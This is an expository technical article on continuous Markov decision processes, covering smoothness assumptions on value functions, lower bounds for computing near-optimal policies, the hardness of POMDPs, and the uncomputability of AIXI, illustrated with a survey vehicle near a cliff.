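# Continuous Markov decision processes: learnability, safe exploration and the limits of computing optimal policies

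## Markov decision processes with continuous states, and what smoothness assumes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making a sequence of choices. At each step the agent observes the state of its world and picks an action, the action earns a reward, and the world moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. The mathematician Richard Bellman described the model under this name in 1957, and it is still the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. The states in a textbook MDP form a finite list, like the squares of a board, while those in a continuous MDP vary along a continuum, as positions, temperatures and degrees of belief do.

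An agent with a continuous state space only ever visits a tiny fraction of its states, so it has to act in states it has never visited, usually following a policy that nobody has shown to be optimal. Most arguments for trusting such a policy assume smoothness, which means roughly that similar states have similar consequences. This assumption comes in several versions, and some are much stronger than they look.

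### A vehicle, a track and a cliff

Suppose a survey vehicle drives on a straight track ten metres long that ends at a cliff. Its state x is its distance from the edge in metres. In each step it can stay where it is or move up to two metres in either direction. Its camera captures more of the valley from close to the edge, so the vehicle earns 10 − x points per step. If it goes over the edge, it stays at the bottom and earns nothing from then on. The bottom is therefore a trap, which is a state that permanently lowers the reward an agent can obtain.

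A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each state. "Drive to two metres from the edge and stop" is a policy. Its value at a state is the expected total reward from there on, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

V_π(x) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

With γ = 0.9, a vehicle that stays parked four metres from the edge earns six points at every step, so its value is 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. No state can have a value above 100 or below 0.

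Write V(x) for the best value that any policy can reach from x. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(x) = max over actions a of [ r(x) + γ E V(x′) ]

Here x′ is the next state, which may be random. The equation also gives a way to approximate V, because substituting any guess for V into the right-hand side produces a better guess. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2026) uses the standard fact that each substitution multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A policy is optimal if its value equals V in every state, and ε-optimal if its value is at most ε below V in every state.

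A continuous MDP usually has continuous states but discrete time. The vehicle's position varies continuously, but the vehicle acts in separate steps, waiting for the outcome of each action before taking the next. Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, treat both discrete and continuous time. In continuous time, the discounted sum becomes an integral.

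Planning also differs from learning. Planning means computing a good policy when the engineers already know exactly how the vehicle responds to its throttle and how the wind blows. If they do not know, the vehicle has to find out by driving close to a cliff. According to MIT's lecture slides *Approximate off-line MDP methods* (2026), no exact general-purpose algorithm exists for continuous states even with a known model, and most current applications of reinforcement learning are attempts to solve this planning problem.

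### What one measurement is worth

For a finite MDP, a learner can keep a table with one entry per state and fill in what it observes. The entries are independent, so a thousand visits to one square add nothing to the entry for the next, but with enough time the learner can visit every square. It can't visit every position on the track, because there are infinitely many. Even if it learns the value at 4.00 metres as exactly as it likes, the table still holds no information about 4.01. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (Long, Li and Wu, 2026) says methods that count visits break down for this reason, since the learner leaves almost all state-action pairs unvisited over the whole learning process.

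Lipschitz continuity repairs this. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if it changes by at most L times the distance between two points. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, draw the consequence as a picture: through any known point of the function run two straight lines, one with slope L and one with slope −L, and the function stays between them. So a measured value at x₀ limits the value at every other x:

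V(x₀) − L·|x − x₀| ≤ V(x) ≤ V(x₀) + L·|x − x₀|

Suppose the policy is to stay parked and L = 10 points per metre. The vehicle parks at four metres and logs its rewards for a hundred steps, which gives a value of 60 (later rewards add less than 0.003 points). Without moving, the learner knows that the value is between 55 and 65 at 4.5 metres, and between 40 and 80 at six metres. At the far end of the track the limits are 0 and 100, so the measurement adds no information there. With several measurements, the learner uses the lowest upper limit and the highest lower limit for each state. Eleven measurements, one per metre, determine the value of every state on the track to within five points.

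All of this depends on L. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023), which studies this way of extrapolating from noisy data, calls the smallest constant that works for a function its best Lipschitz constant, and treats the existence of such a constant as essential to the method. A learner that uses L = 5 when the best constant is 10 gets limits that are too narrow and therefore false. Two measurements that differ too steeply can reveal the error, but no finite number of measurements can rule it out, because the function may always be steeper somewhere between them.

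### From smooth dynamics to smooth values

We can't get L from the value function, because that is what we are trying to find. Sinclair, Banerjee and Yu (2019), in *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces*, assume that the best values are Lipschitz, but concede that this may be harder to interpret than an assumption about the rewards and transitions. They and others therefore derive L from the rewards and transitions. On the track, the reward changes by one point per metre, so its constant L_r is 1. For the transitions, we need a distance between probability distributions, since the next state may be random.

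The usual choice is the Wasserstein distance W. If each distribution is pictured as a heap of sand, W is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one heap into the other. Asadi and colleagues illustrate it with a world that shifts the agent at random by c₁ to the left or right, and an imperfect model that shifts it by c₂. The Wasserstein distance between the two outcomes is |c₁ − c₂|, so a small error in the model gives a small distance. The proofs rely mainly on another property of W, which is that if a function has Lipschitz constant L, its averages under two distributions differ by at most L·W.

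The Wasserstein condition on transitions requires that, for every action, the distance between the next-state distributions from x and y is at most L_p times the distance between x and y. If a kerb keeps the vehicle from falling off the edge and there is no wind, L_p is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two vehicles taking the same action. It is 1 on level ground, where the distance stays the same, and above 1 over the crest of a hill, where the vehicles roll apart.

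We can derive the value function's constant from the Bellman recipe, starting with the guess that every state is worth zero. We suppose that the estimate has constant L_n after n rounds, and compare two states a distance d apart, taking the same action in both.

- The rewards differ by at most L_r·d.
- The next-state distributions lie at most L_p·d apart, so the expected next values differ by at most L_n·L_p·d, and discounting multiplies this by γ.
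- For this action the total therefore has constant at most L_r + γL_p·L_n. Choosing the best action does not raise it, because a maximum of functions that each change by at most K per metre also changes by at most K per metre.

So L_{n+1} ≤ L_r + γL_p·L_n. Unrolled from zero, this gives L_r times the sum 1 + γL_p + (γL_p)² + …, and if γL_p is below 1 the sum settles at a finite number:

L_V ≤ L_r / (1 − γL_p)

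Asadi and colleagues prove this for several update rules besides the maximum. Zhang and colleagues, who use the same formula, call the requirement mild. Here is how it behaves with L_r = 1 and γ = 0.9:

| L_p | γL_p | Largest change in value per metre | Limits at 4.5 m after measuring 60 at 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 55 to 65 |
| 1.1 | 0.99 | 100 | 10 to 100 |
| 1.2 | 1.08 | no bound | 0 to 100 |

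Calling the smoothness assumption "mild" seems generous. If the ground widens the gap between two states by a tenth at each step, the constant is ten times larger than on level ground. On a track where all values lie between 0 and 100, a constant of 100 means that a measurement doesn't constrain values more than 60 centimetres away. The constant for level ground is tight, because a parked vehicle has value 10·(10 − x), which changes by exactly ten points per metre.

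A better proof could not repair the failure at γL_p ≥ 1, as Wang and Blanchet (2026) show with a small example in *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control*. The states run from 0 to 1, and the only action doubles the state, stopping at 1. For any α between 0 and 1, they set γ = 2^(−α) and choose a Lipschitz reward that makes the value function x^α. With α = ½, the value function is the square root of x, which is infinitely steep at zero and therefore not Lipschitz. Its average slope is 100 between 0 and 0.0001, and 1,000 between 0 and 0.000001. This happens even without randomness or a choice of actions, because two nearby starting states separate faster than discounting reduces the effect of their difference.

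Harder and Peitz study the value of a fixed policy on a bounded state space, where L measures how fast trajectories separate under that policy. If L is below 1/γ, the value is Lipschitz. If L is above 1/γ, a measurement still gives some information about nearby states, because the value is Hölder continuous: the values of two states a distance d apart differ by at most a constant times d^β, with β = ln(1/γ)/ln L. (At L = 1/γ, any β below 1 will do.) For γ = 0.9 and L = 1.2, β is about 0.58, and a learner who moves a hundred times closer to a measured state shrinks the limit on the difference to 7 percent of what it was. For L = 2, β is about 0.15, and the same move only halves the limit. The square-root example has exactly this exponent, so no better exponent holds in general.

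The constant L_p measures the most that a single step can stretch distances anywhere in the state space, which can be far too pessimistic. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) instead uses the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the long-run exponential rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate. It finds that the value function is Lipschitz at the starting state when this rate is below −log γ, which is about 0.105 per step for γ = 0.9. A single region where trajectories separate quickly then does little harm if they separate slowly elsewhere.

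The smoothness of a value function also depends on how sharply the policy's action changes from state to state, a rate written L_π. For a fixed policy, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives a constant that adds the sensitivity to the state and L_π times the sensitivity to the action. On the track, where the reward does not depend on the action, the formula becomes 1/(1 − 0.9·(1 + L_π)). A policy that switches from full speed ahead to full reverse at some point has no finite L_π, so the formula gives no bound. It also gives none for a policy that covers a fifth of the remaining distance to the two-metre mark in each step, because L_π is then 0.2 and 0.9 times 1.2 exceeds 1, which makes the denominator negative. Yet this policy shrinks the gap between vehicles to 0.8 of its former size in each step, and its value changes by only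 3.6 points per metre. The formula misses this because it adds the sizes of two effects that here work against each other, so a missing bound does not prove that the value function is rough.

Many results drop the discount and let the agent act for a fixed number of steps H, the horizon. Only the end of the task then limits the constant's growth. Sinclair and colleagues obtain the constant L_r·(1 + L_p + L_p² + … + L_p^(H−1)) at the first step. With L_r = 1, L_p = 2 and H = 20, the constant is 1,048,575, so two starting points a thousandth of a millimetre apart could differ in value by about one point. Long and colleagues note that a learner's guarantee generally depends on this exponential quantity. They avoid the problem by assuming L_p is below 1, which keeps the constant below L_r/(1 − L_p) for any horizon. This assumption also excludes level ground, where vehicles keep the same distance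 apart and L_p = 1.

### Smoothness that comes from noise

A condition on the total variation distance between next-state distributions can make the value function Lipschitz without any limit on γL_p. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one set of outcomes, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The condition requires the distance between the next-state distributions from two starting states to be at most L_tv times the distance between those states. Transitions satisfy this condition when they have a probability density that is Lipschitz in the starting state.

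The derivation is shorter than the one for the Wasserstein condition. The two next-state distributions largely overlap, and the overlap cancels, leaving a share of the probability of at most L_tv·d. Even if all of that share moves from the worst state to the best one, the expected next value changes by at most L_tv·d·R, where R is the range of possible values. Hence L_V ≤ L_r + γ·L_tv·R. This bound does not depend on the previous round's constant, so the constant cannot compound over rounds. Over a fixed horizon of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, Sinclair and colleagues get 2·L_tv·H + L_r, which grows linearly with H.

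Without the kerb, the difference between the two conditions matters in practice. When there is no wind, a vehicle that drives two metres towards the edge from x = 2.00 stops on the brink, and one that does so from 1.99 falls. If the bottom of the cliff counts as ten metres from every point of the track, a gap of one centimetre becomes ten metres in one step. The same happens however small the gap, so no finite L_p exists. If wind shifts the vehicle in each step by up to half a metre either way, with all shifts equally likely, the chance of falling changes by at most one percentage point per centimetre. L_tv is then 1 per metre, and the value function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + 0.9·1·100 = 91. The Wasserstein condition also holds, but with L_p = 10, which is far too large to be useful.

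A constant of 91 is finite but of little use, because on a scale from 0 to 100, one measurement constrains the value only at points within about a metre. The constant grows as the wind drops. If the gusts span ten centimetres instead of a metre, it is 901, and in still air the condition fails. Sinclair and colleagues point out this weakness of total variation. A deterministic transition puts all its probability on one point, and the total variation distance between two such distributions is 1 whenever their points differ, however close the points are. The total variation condition therefore leaves out deterministic machines, which the Wasserstein condition covers if they do not stretch the distances between states too much.

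*Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020), which studies the probability of reaching a goal, also requires that the set of available actions not change abruptly between nearby states. Suppose a safety lock blocks forward driving within a metre of the edge. A vehicle 1.01 metres from the edge then has options that one at 0.99 metres lacks, so smooth transitions no longer guarantee that the two states have close values.

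Since noise smooths the value function, one can also add it deliberately. Harder and Peitz prove that if the reward is bounded and differentiable, adding a little Gaussian noise at every step makes the value function differentiable, even for systems whose noise-free value function is nowhere differentiable. Wang and Blanchet get a similar effect by letting an adversary shift the next-state distribution by up to a Wasserstein distance δ and computing the best value achievable under the worst such shift. Under their assumptions, this worst-case value is Lipschitz for every positive δ, with a constant that may grow like 1/δ as δ shrinks. In both cases, though, the smooth function belongs to an altered problem, with noise or an adversary that the real vehicle may not face, and its smoothness doesn't establish how well a policy made for that problem does on the real track.

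### How much do continuous states add?

The AI safety theorists Michael Cohen and Vanessa Kosoy disagreed in an online discussion about whether MDPs are a useful framework for thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. Cohen thought the main benefit of finite MDPs was that once an agent has stored a state's value, it need not re-evaluate the plans that lead through that state. He expected an advanced agent to owe more of its success to never examining most plans. Kosoy answered that finite MDPs are a good place to start because proofs are easier there and some carry over to continuous MDPs, which she considered far more general.

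Cohen doubted that last part. He conjectured, "wildly and informally", that a continuous MDP is not much more powerful than a finite one if its state space is compact and its transitions are Lipschitz. For the vehicle, a compact state space would be a track of finite length that includes its end points. Kosoy disagreed, replying that continuous MDPs describe many environments that a finite MDP can only approximate, and that they can be much harder to solve. Her example was partially observable MDPs, in which the agent sees only signals about the state. These become continuous MDPs when the agent's beliefs are treated as states.

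Much depends on what "powerful" means, as Kosoy asked. On the vehicle's track, Cohen's intuition looks sound. With L = 10, fifty evenly spaced measurements determine every value to within one point, and a problem with fifty states is small and finite. But a machine with six such coordinates needs 50⁶ measurements at the same spacing, more than fifteen billion. That number is still finite, so it supports Cohen if "powerful" refers to what a model can describe, and Kosoy if it refers to how much computation the model takes to solve. Kosoy also remarked that a learner whose prior treats all transition rules alike cannot learn about a state without visiting it, whereas a more structured prior can permit much faster learning. A Lipschitz assumption is one such structure.

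They also disagreed about regret, the reward that a learner gives up while learning, relative to a reference policy. Theorists like to prove that average regret goes to zero. Cohen called such bounds unrealistic for an AGI because no action in the real world can be fully undone, so an agent that picks an action on its own can never be sure that it is acting optimally. It could be sure only by asking an optimal teacher about every action, which would make it useless. Kosoy replied that a regret bound can be made relative to the agent's own prior, and then requires only that some actions be approximately recoverable, which she took to be true of the world. She argued that rational behaviour towards irreversible actions should also have a mathematical description, possibly one that resembles a regret bound. She added that an algorithm should at least do well in worlds where every action can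 be undone, a test she considered necessary but not sufficient. Neither offered a proof in the discussion, and they were partly addressing different questions. Cohen denied that such a bound could describe an AGI at work in the world, while Kosoy mostly defended it as a test that a candidate algorithm has to pass beforehand.

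## Proofs that optimal policies cannot be computed in general

Smoothness lets an agent extrapolate from the states it has visited, but even an agent that knows a smooth world completely may have no way to find the best policy in it. Whether an optimal policy exists, whether an algorithm can compute it exactly, and how much computation it takes to get within ε of it are separate questions. Their answers can differ for the same problem, and people often cite a proof about one as if it settled another.

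### Problems without an optimal policy

Put the survey vehicle two metres from the cliff edge in still air, and suppose it can stop exactly on the brink without falling. Its gearbox allows any move strictly shorter than two metres. In one step the vehicle can get to a distance d from the edge, where d may be as small as the driver likes but not zero, and a second step takes it to the brink. With γ = 0.9 this plan is worth

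8 + 0.9·(10 − d) + 0.81·100 = 98 − 0.9d

A smaller d always gives a better plan, so there is no best plan. In practice the loss is trivial, since a d of one centimetre lowers the score by less than a hundredth of a point.

There is no best move because the set of allowed moves is open. It contains moves as close to two metres as one likes, but not two metres itself. If the gearbox also allows exactly two metres, the set is compact, and driving straight to the brink is optimal. Compactness alone isn't enough. If reaching the brink counts as falling, the value of a move drops abruptly at two metres, and again there is no best move. The usual conditions are therefore that the available actions form a compact set and that the reward and the expected value of the next state vary continuously with the action. A continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, so with bounded, discounted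 rewards the Bellman equation has a best action in every state, and a policy that always picks such an action is optimal. *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1989) makes assumptions of this kind.

With an infinite horizon, an optimal policy may also fail to exist, even with two actions and a handful of states. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, describe a machine with the actions "wait" and "commit". Each wait may make the machine ready, but no signal shows whether it has. Committing succeeds if the machine is ready and fails permanently if it is not. If each wait has an even chance of making the machine ready, ten waits followed by a commit succeed with probability 1 − 1/1024. Each additional wait before committing raises this probability, but a policy that waits forever never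 succeeds. The probability of success can therefore get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so no policy is optimal.

With discounting, this example has an optimal policy. If success is worth one point and each wait multiplies that value by 0.9, the best policy is to wait three times, which earns an expected 0.638 points, compared with 0.608 for two waits and 0.615 for four. In all these examples, ε-optimal policies exist for every positive ε, so the lack of an optimal policy is not much of a problem by itself.

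### Problems with an exact solution

Linear programming can compute an optimal policy for a finite MDP with known transitions and discounted rewards in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The optimal values are the smallest numbers V(s) that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) for every state and action. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that deciding whether some policy exceeds a given value is P-complete, according to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001). The problem is therefore among the hardest that can be solved in polynomial time, and parallel computers probably can't speed it up much.

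"Size of the input" here means the size of the full table of states. A machine with 40 on/off components has about a trillion states, although an engineer can describe it on a page. Lusena and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm given such a short description instead of the table can even approximate the best value to within a fixed number of points, so a problem with finitely many states can still be hard. Their construction is a worst case that uses enormous rewards, so it is weak evidence about how hard the problem is for a typical machine.

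A few continuous problems also have exact solutions. The best known is the linear-quadratic regulator, in which the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. Suppose a vehicle's deviation x from its lane changes to x + u + noise when it steers by u, at a cost of x² + u² per step. The lowest expected cost then has the form p·x² plus a constant. Substituting this into the Bellman equation with γ = 0.9 gives a quadratic equation for p, whose positive solution is about 1.59, and the optimal policy is to correct 59 percent of the deviation in every step. The solution exists because the Bellman equation turns one quadratic function into another, so the value function reduces to two numbers. It doesn't depend on the cost being Lipschitz, which x² isn't on an unbounded line. Changing the cost or adding a wall beside the lane usually removes the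 property that makes the exact solution possible.

### How many queries an accurate value takes

Without such a formula, an algorithm can only examine the problem at finitely many points, so in general it can't determine the value function exactly. Chow and Tsitsiklis asked how many points it needs to approximate the value function to within ε.

In this problem the state has n coordinates and the action has m, all between 0 and 1. Each step has a cost, which the agent tries to minimize, and the next state has a probability density that depends on the current state and action. The cost and the density are both Lipschitz with constant K. As the previous section explained, noise of this kind makes the value function Lipschitz too, so these problems are well behaved. The algorithm can access the cost and the density only by querying an oracle. For each query it picks a current state, an action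 and a next state, and the oracle returns the cost and the density at that point. The algorithm may use earlier answers to choose later queries, and its use of infinite-precision arithmetic is not counted against it.

The lower bound comes from an adversary argument, which changes the problem in places where the algorithm has not looked:

1. Run the algorithm on a dull problem, in which the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does, and the cost is the first coordinate of the state.
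2. Divide the space of possible queries, which has 2n + m dimensions, into cubic cells of width δ. If the algorithm has made fewer queries than about a quarter of the number of cells, then at least half of the grid's states have an action whose possible outcomes it has mostly left unexamined.
3. Alter the density inside the unexamined cells. Where the next state is cheap, add a "pyramid", a bump of height δ/2 with sides of slope 1. Subtract the same number of pyramids where the next state is expensive. The density still integrates to 1 and is no steeper than the Lipschitz condition allows.
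4. Run the algorithm on the altered problem. Every query returns the same answer as before, so the output is the same, although a well-chosen action now leads to cheaper states.

Each pyramid is tiny, but together the many pyramids move a share of the probability proportional to δ. This lowers the cost a little in every step, so the optimal values of the two problems differ by an amount proportional to δ/(1 − γ). One output can't be within ε of both values if they differ by more than 2ε. The algorithm therefore needs cells no wider than some constant times (1 − γ)ε, and it has to query a fixed share of them.

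The first theorem assumes mixing, which means that a fixed share ρ of the next-state probability is the same for every state and action, so the effect of the starting point fades quickly. For any K above 0, any ρ between 0 and 1 and any n and m, the number of queries in the worst case is at least of order

1 / ((1 − γ)·ε)^(2n+m)

Without the mixing assumption, for every n and m there is some K for which the number is at least of order

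1 / ((1 − γ)²·ε)^(2n+m)

The proof of the second bound starts from a problem in which the agent loses one point per step in one region of the state space, loses nothing in another, and can leave neither. The altered problem has hidden pyramids that give the agent a small chance, proportional to δ, of jumping from the first region to the second. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because the agent gets this chance in every step and a successful jump prevents all later losses. The result holds only for some K because a very small K makes the density almost flat. Mixing then holds automatically, and no one can prove a better bound than the first.

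With cells of width 0.01, a problem with two state coordinates and one action coordinate has 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ cells. A computer making a billion queries per second would cover them in ten seconds. Six state coordinates and two action coordinates give 100¹⁴ = 10²⁸ cells, which would take the same computer about 300 billion years. The theorems don't specify a constant factor, so these counts only illustrate the growth. Halving ε multiplies the number of cells by 32 in the small problem and by 16,384 in the large one. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 has a greater effect, multiplying the small problem's cells by 10⁵ with mixing and by 10¹⁰ without it.

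The previous section counted about fifteen billion measurements for a machine with six coordinates, assuming that each measurement returns the value of a state. Here the algorithm has to compute values from the transition rule, which depends on the current state, the next state and the action, so the exponent is 2n + m instead of n.

These bounds follow from a lack of information about the problem, so they don't depend on any unproven conjecture. Simple discretisation needs no more queries than this order, so no algorithm of this type can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Measuring the error as an average over states doesn't help, because the two problems differ on a sizeable share of the state space. However, the bounds describe the worst problem in a very large class, for an algorithm that knows only K and the answers to its queries and doesn't choose the queries at random.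 An engineer who has the machine's equations can exploit them, as the linear-quadratic regulator does.

### Knowing a good policy and knowing its value

The bounds concern values, but an agent needs a policy. A remark in the 1989 paper extended the bounds to ε-optimal policies, because anyone who has such a policy also has the optimal value to within ε. In *Errata "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"*, Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) concede that this argument doesn't establish the claim. They still consider the claim "most likely to be true" and suggest that constructions similar to the original ones could prove it.

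Finding an optimal policy can take far fewer queries than computing its value. If the agent has only one action, there is only one policy, so it is optimal and finding it takes no queries. The bounds for values still apply, as the 1989 paper notes, with m set to 0. With six state coordinates and cells of width 0.01, computing that policy's value would take 10²⁴ cells. When the agent has a choice of actions, finding a good policy may well be as hard as computing the values, but these two papers leave that unproven. Their bounds still matter for trust, because an agent may already have the best policy even when certifying its value with an algorithm of this kind is infeasible.

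### Hidden states as continuous beliefs

Kosoy's example of continuous MDPs that can be hard to solve was partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), with the agent's beliefs as states. The conversion is standard, and Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition*, set it out for games, of which POMDPs are the one-player case. A belief gives a probability for each possible state. After an action a and a signal s, the agent updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

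b′(k′) = Σ_k b(k)·p(k′, s | k, a) / (the same expression summed over all k′)

Here p(k′, s | k, a) is the probability that action a leads from state k to state k′ and produces the signal s. The reward of an action under a belief is the average of its rewards in the possible states. The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the signal, so beliefs satisfy the Markov property even though individual signals don't.

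Suppose the ground ahead of the vehicle is equally likely to be firm or undermined, and a sensor is right 80 percent of the time. One warning raises the probability of undermined ground from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94. If the second reading is instead an all-clear, the probability returns to 0.5. Even with only two hidden states, the belief can take any value between 0 and 1, and a POMDP with k hidden states gives an MDP whose state space has k − 1 dimensions.

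The value functions of these belief MDPs are smooth without any further assumption. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward of a fixed strategy changes by at most the distance between the two starting beliefs, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. This holds because the expected reward is an average over the hidden starting states, weighted by the belief. For a single agent, the same bound holds for the best achievable average reward. A POMDP therefore has a Lipschitz value function with constant 1, yet some of the strongest impossibility results in this field are about POMDPs.

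Finding an optimal policy is hard even over short horizons. One proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each. 3SAT is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it (the conjecture P ≠ NP). Lusena and colleagues turn the formula into a POMDP in which the agent goes through the clauses in order. At each point the agent sees the name of a variable, but not the clause it is in, and answers "true" or "false". If the answer satisfies the clause, the agent moves on to the next one. If all three answers in a clause fail, it gets no reward. The agent earns a reward only after satisfying the last clause. A policy without memory must give the same answer whenever it sees the same variable, so it earns the reward exactly when its answers satisfy the formula.

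This also rules out approximation. Every policy earns either the full reward or none, so an algorithm that guarantees any fixed fraction of the best reward has to find a satisfying assignment whenever one exists. Lusena and colleagues also conclude that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a memoryless policy at least as good as the average memoryless policy.

An agent with a memory faces a harder class of problems. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe it is larger than both P and NP. Deciding whether a POMDP with as many steps as states has a history-dependent policy with a value above zero is very similar to a problem that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved PSPACE-complete in 1987. Lusena and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed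 fraction of the best value only if P = PSPACE. In their construction, the agent sets some variables of a formula, the others are set at random, and the agent then has to repeat all the values while the process checks the formula. An agent with a memory could cheat by changing its answers, so the process secretly stores one variable at the start and ejects the agent if it contradicts the stored value. Repeating the process enough times removes any advantage from cheating.

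Lusena and colleagues note that fast algorithms may come close to the optimum on many POMDPs, but nobody can guarantee that they always will. They suggest that experiments may be the most appropriate way to judge an approximation algorithm, at least if it has to be judged in reasonable time.

### What discounting changes

Over an infinite horizon, some of these problems are undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case, however long it runs. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that it is undecidable whether a POMDP has a policy above a given value. *A Note on Quantum Markov Models* (Tamon and Xie, 2019) summarises what is known for total, average and discounted reward, the three usual ways of adding up rewards. The exact question is undecidable for all three. Approximating the optimum is undecidable for total and average reward, but decidable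 for discounted reward.

Other papers blur this distinction. The overview table of Lusena and colleagues lists approximation over an infinite horizon as "uncomputable" without naming the reward criterion, although their theorem covers only average reward. Later papers sometimes say without qualification that planning in POMDPs is undecidable. A reader could wrongly conclude that no algorithm can approximate an optimal policy for a discounted POMDP.

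The proof for average reward starts from the fact that no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it ever halts (the halting problem). Following Madani and his co-authors, Lusena and colleagues build, for any given program, a POMDP without useful signals. If the program halts, one policy has an average reward of at least 1 − δ and all the others get at most δ, where δ can be arbitrarily small. If the program never halts, no policy does well. Even a crude approximation of the best value would therefore reveal whether the program halts, so no algorithm can compute one in general.

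With discounting, the algorithm can ignore rewards far enough in the future. If rewards lie between 0 and R, everything after the first H steps is worth at most γ^H·R/(1 − γ), so the algorithm picks an H that makes this bound smaller than ε. There are only finitely many sequences of actions and signals up to step H. The algorithm works backwards through the tree of these sequences, averaging over signals and choosing the best action at each point, to find the best H-step policy. Whatever the agent does after step H, this policy is within ε of the optimum from the agent's starting belief.

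Even when an optimal policy can be computed, the computation may be too large to carry out. With the vehicle's rewards of up to 10 and γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards after the first 44 steps total less than one point. With two actions and two signals, a tree of that depth has 4⁴⁴ branches, or about 3·10²⁶. With γ = 0.99 and the same relative accuracy of 1 percent, the horizon H is 459 and the tree has about 10²⁷⁶ branches. Practical algorithms avoid much of this work by merging branches that lead to similar beliefs, but the PSPACE result makes it unlikely that any of them avoids it in every case.

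The same argument shows why exact questions are a problem, such as whether the best value exceeds 50. Longer and longer horizons enclose the value in a shrinking interval. If the value is 50.001 or 49.999, the interval eventually excludes 50 and the algorithm can answer. But if the value is exactly 50, the interval always contains it and the algorithm never stops. The method does not work at all for average reward, because the first H steps contribute nothing to an average over an endless future, however large H is.

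| Problem, with a known model | Exact answer | Answer within a fixed error |
|---|---|---|
| Finite MDP given as a table, discounted | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| POMDP, as many steps as states | PSPACE-complete | not in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE (relative error) |
| POMDP, infinite horizon, discounted | undecidable | computable, possibly at enormous cost |
| POMDP, infinite horizon, total or average reward | undecidable | undecidable |

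Reaching a goal with no deadline is an undiscounted problem. Asadi and colleagues report that the best probability of reaching a target in a POMDP is undecidable, even approximately. They also report that it is undecidable whether policies can bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1. They prove that this last question becomes NP-complete if the agent may use only a fixed amount of memory. The question is then still hard, but an algorithm can answer it, and engineers usually want small controllers anyway.

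Long-run average rewards can also be approximated if the agent's beliefs eventually stop depending on where they started. The 2026 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues states this as a "Doeblin condition". For each way of acting, there must be some belief that the agent has a positive chance of coming close to after a set number of steps, whatever belief it started with. This holds, for example, if every action in every state can lead to every combination of next state and signal. If the condition holds and both the number of steps and the chance are computable, an algorithm can approximate the long-run average by rounding beliefs to a finite grid. Exact computation remains undecidable. Like discounting, the condition keeps an early rounding error from affecting the whole future. But it excludes any world with an avoidable trap, because an agent that starts in the trap and one that stays out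 of it never come to hold similar beliefs.

### When the whole history is the state

Any environment becomes an MDP if the state is the entire history so far. No state then occurs twice, and there is no obvious way to measure how similar two histories are. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, study what agents can compute in this setting, with finitely many actions and observations and bounded rewards.

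If the agent knows the environment, and the environment's probabilities and the discounting are computable, the truncation argument works unchanged and an ε-optimal policy is computable. An exactly optimal policy is harder to compute because two actions can have exactly the same value, and better approximations never confirm that the values are equal, just as in the example with the value of 50. The optimal policy is then only guaranteed to be limit computable, which means that a program can keep revising its answer and will eventually settle on the right one, but there may be no way to know when it has.

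AIXI is a theoretical agent that doesn't know its environment. It gives a prior weight to every environment that a computer program can describe, and picks the action with the highest expected reward under this mixture. Leike and Hutter prove that no version of AIXI is computable. If one were, a programmer could write an environment that contains a copy of it, gives no reward as long as the agent acts as the copy would, and gives full reward forever once the agent deviates. This environment is itself a program, so AIXI gives it some positive weight w. As long as AIXI follows its own policy it receives no reward, so its expected reward eventually drops below w. Deviating is then worth at least w in expectation, because the environment with weight w would give full reward. AIXI maximises expected reward, so it would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the copy predicts its actions.

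Accepting an error of ε doesn't make AIXI computable in general. For some choices of the programming language that defines the prior, every ε-optimal version has to solve undecidable problems. Planning only a finite number of steps ahead no longer helps, because the agent can't compute the probabilities in its mixture even for the next step.

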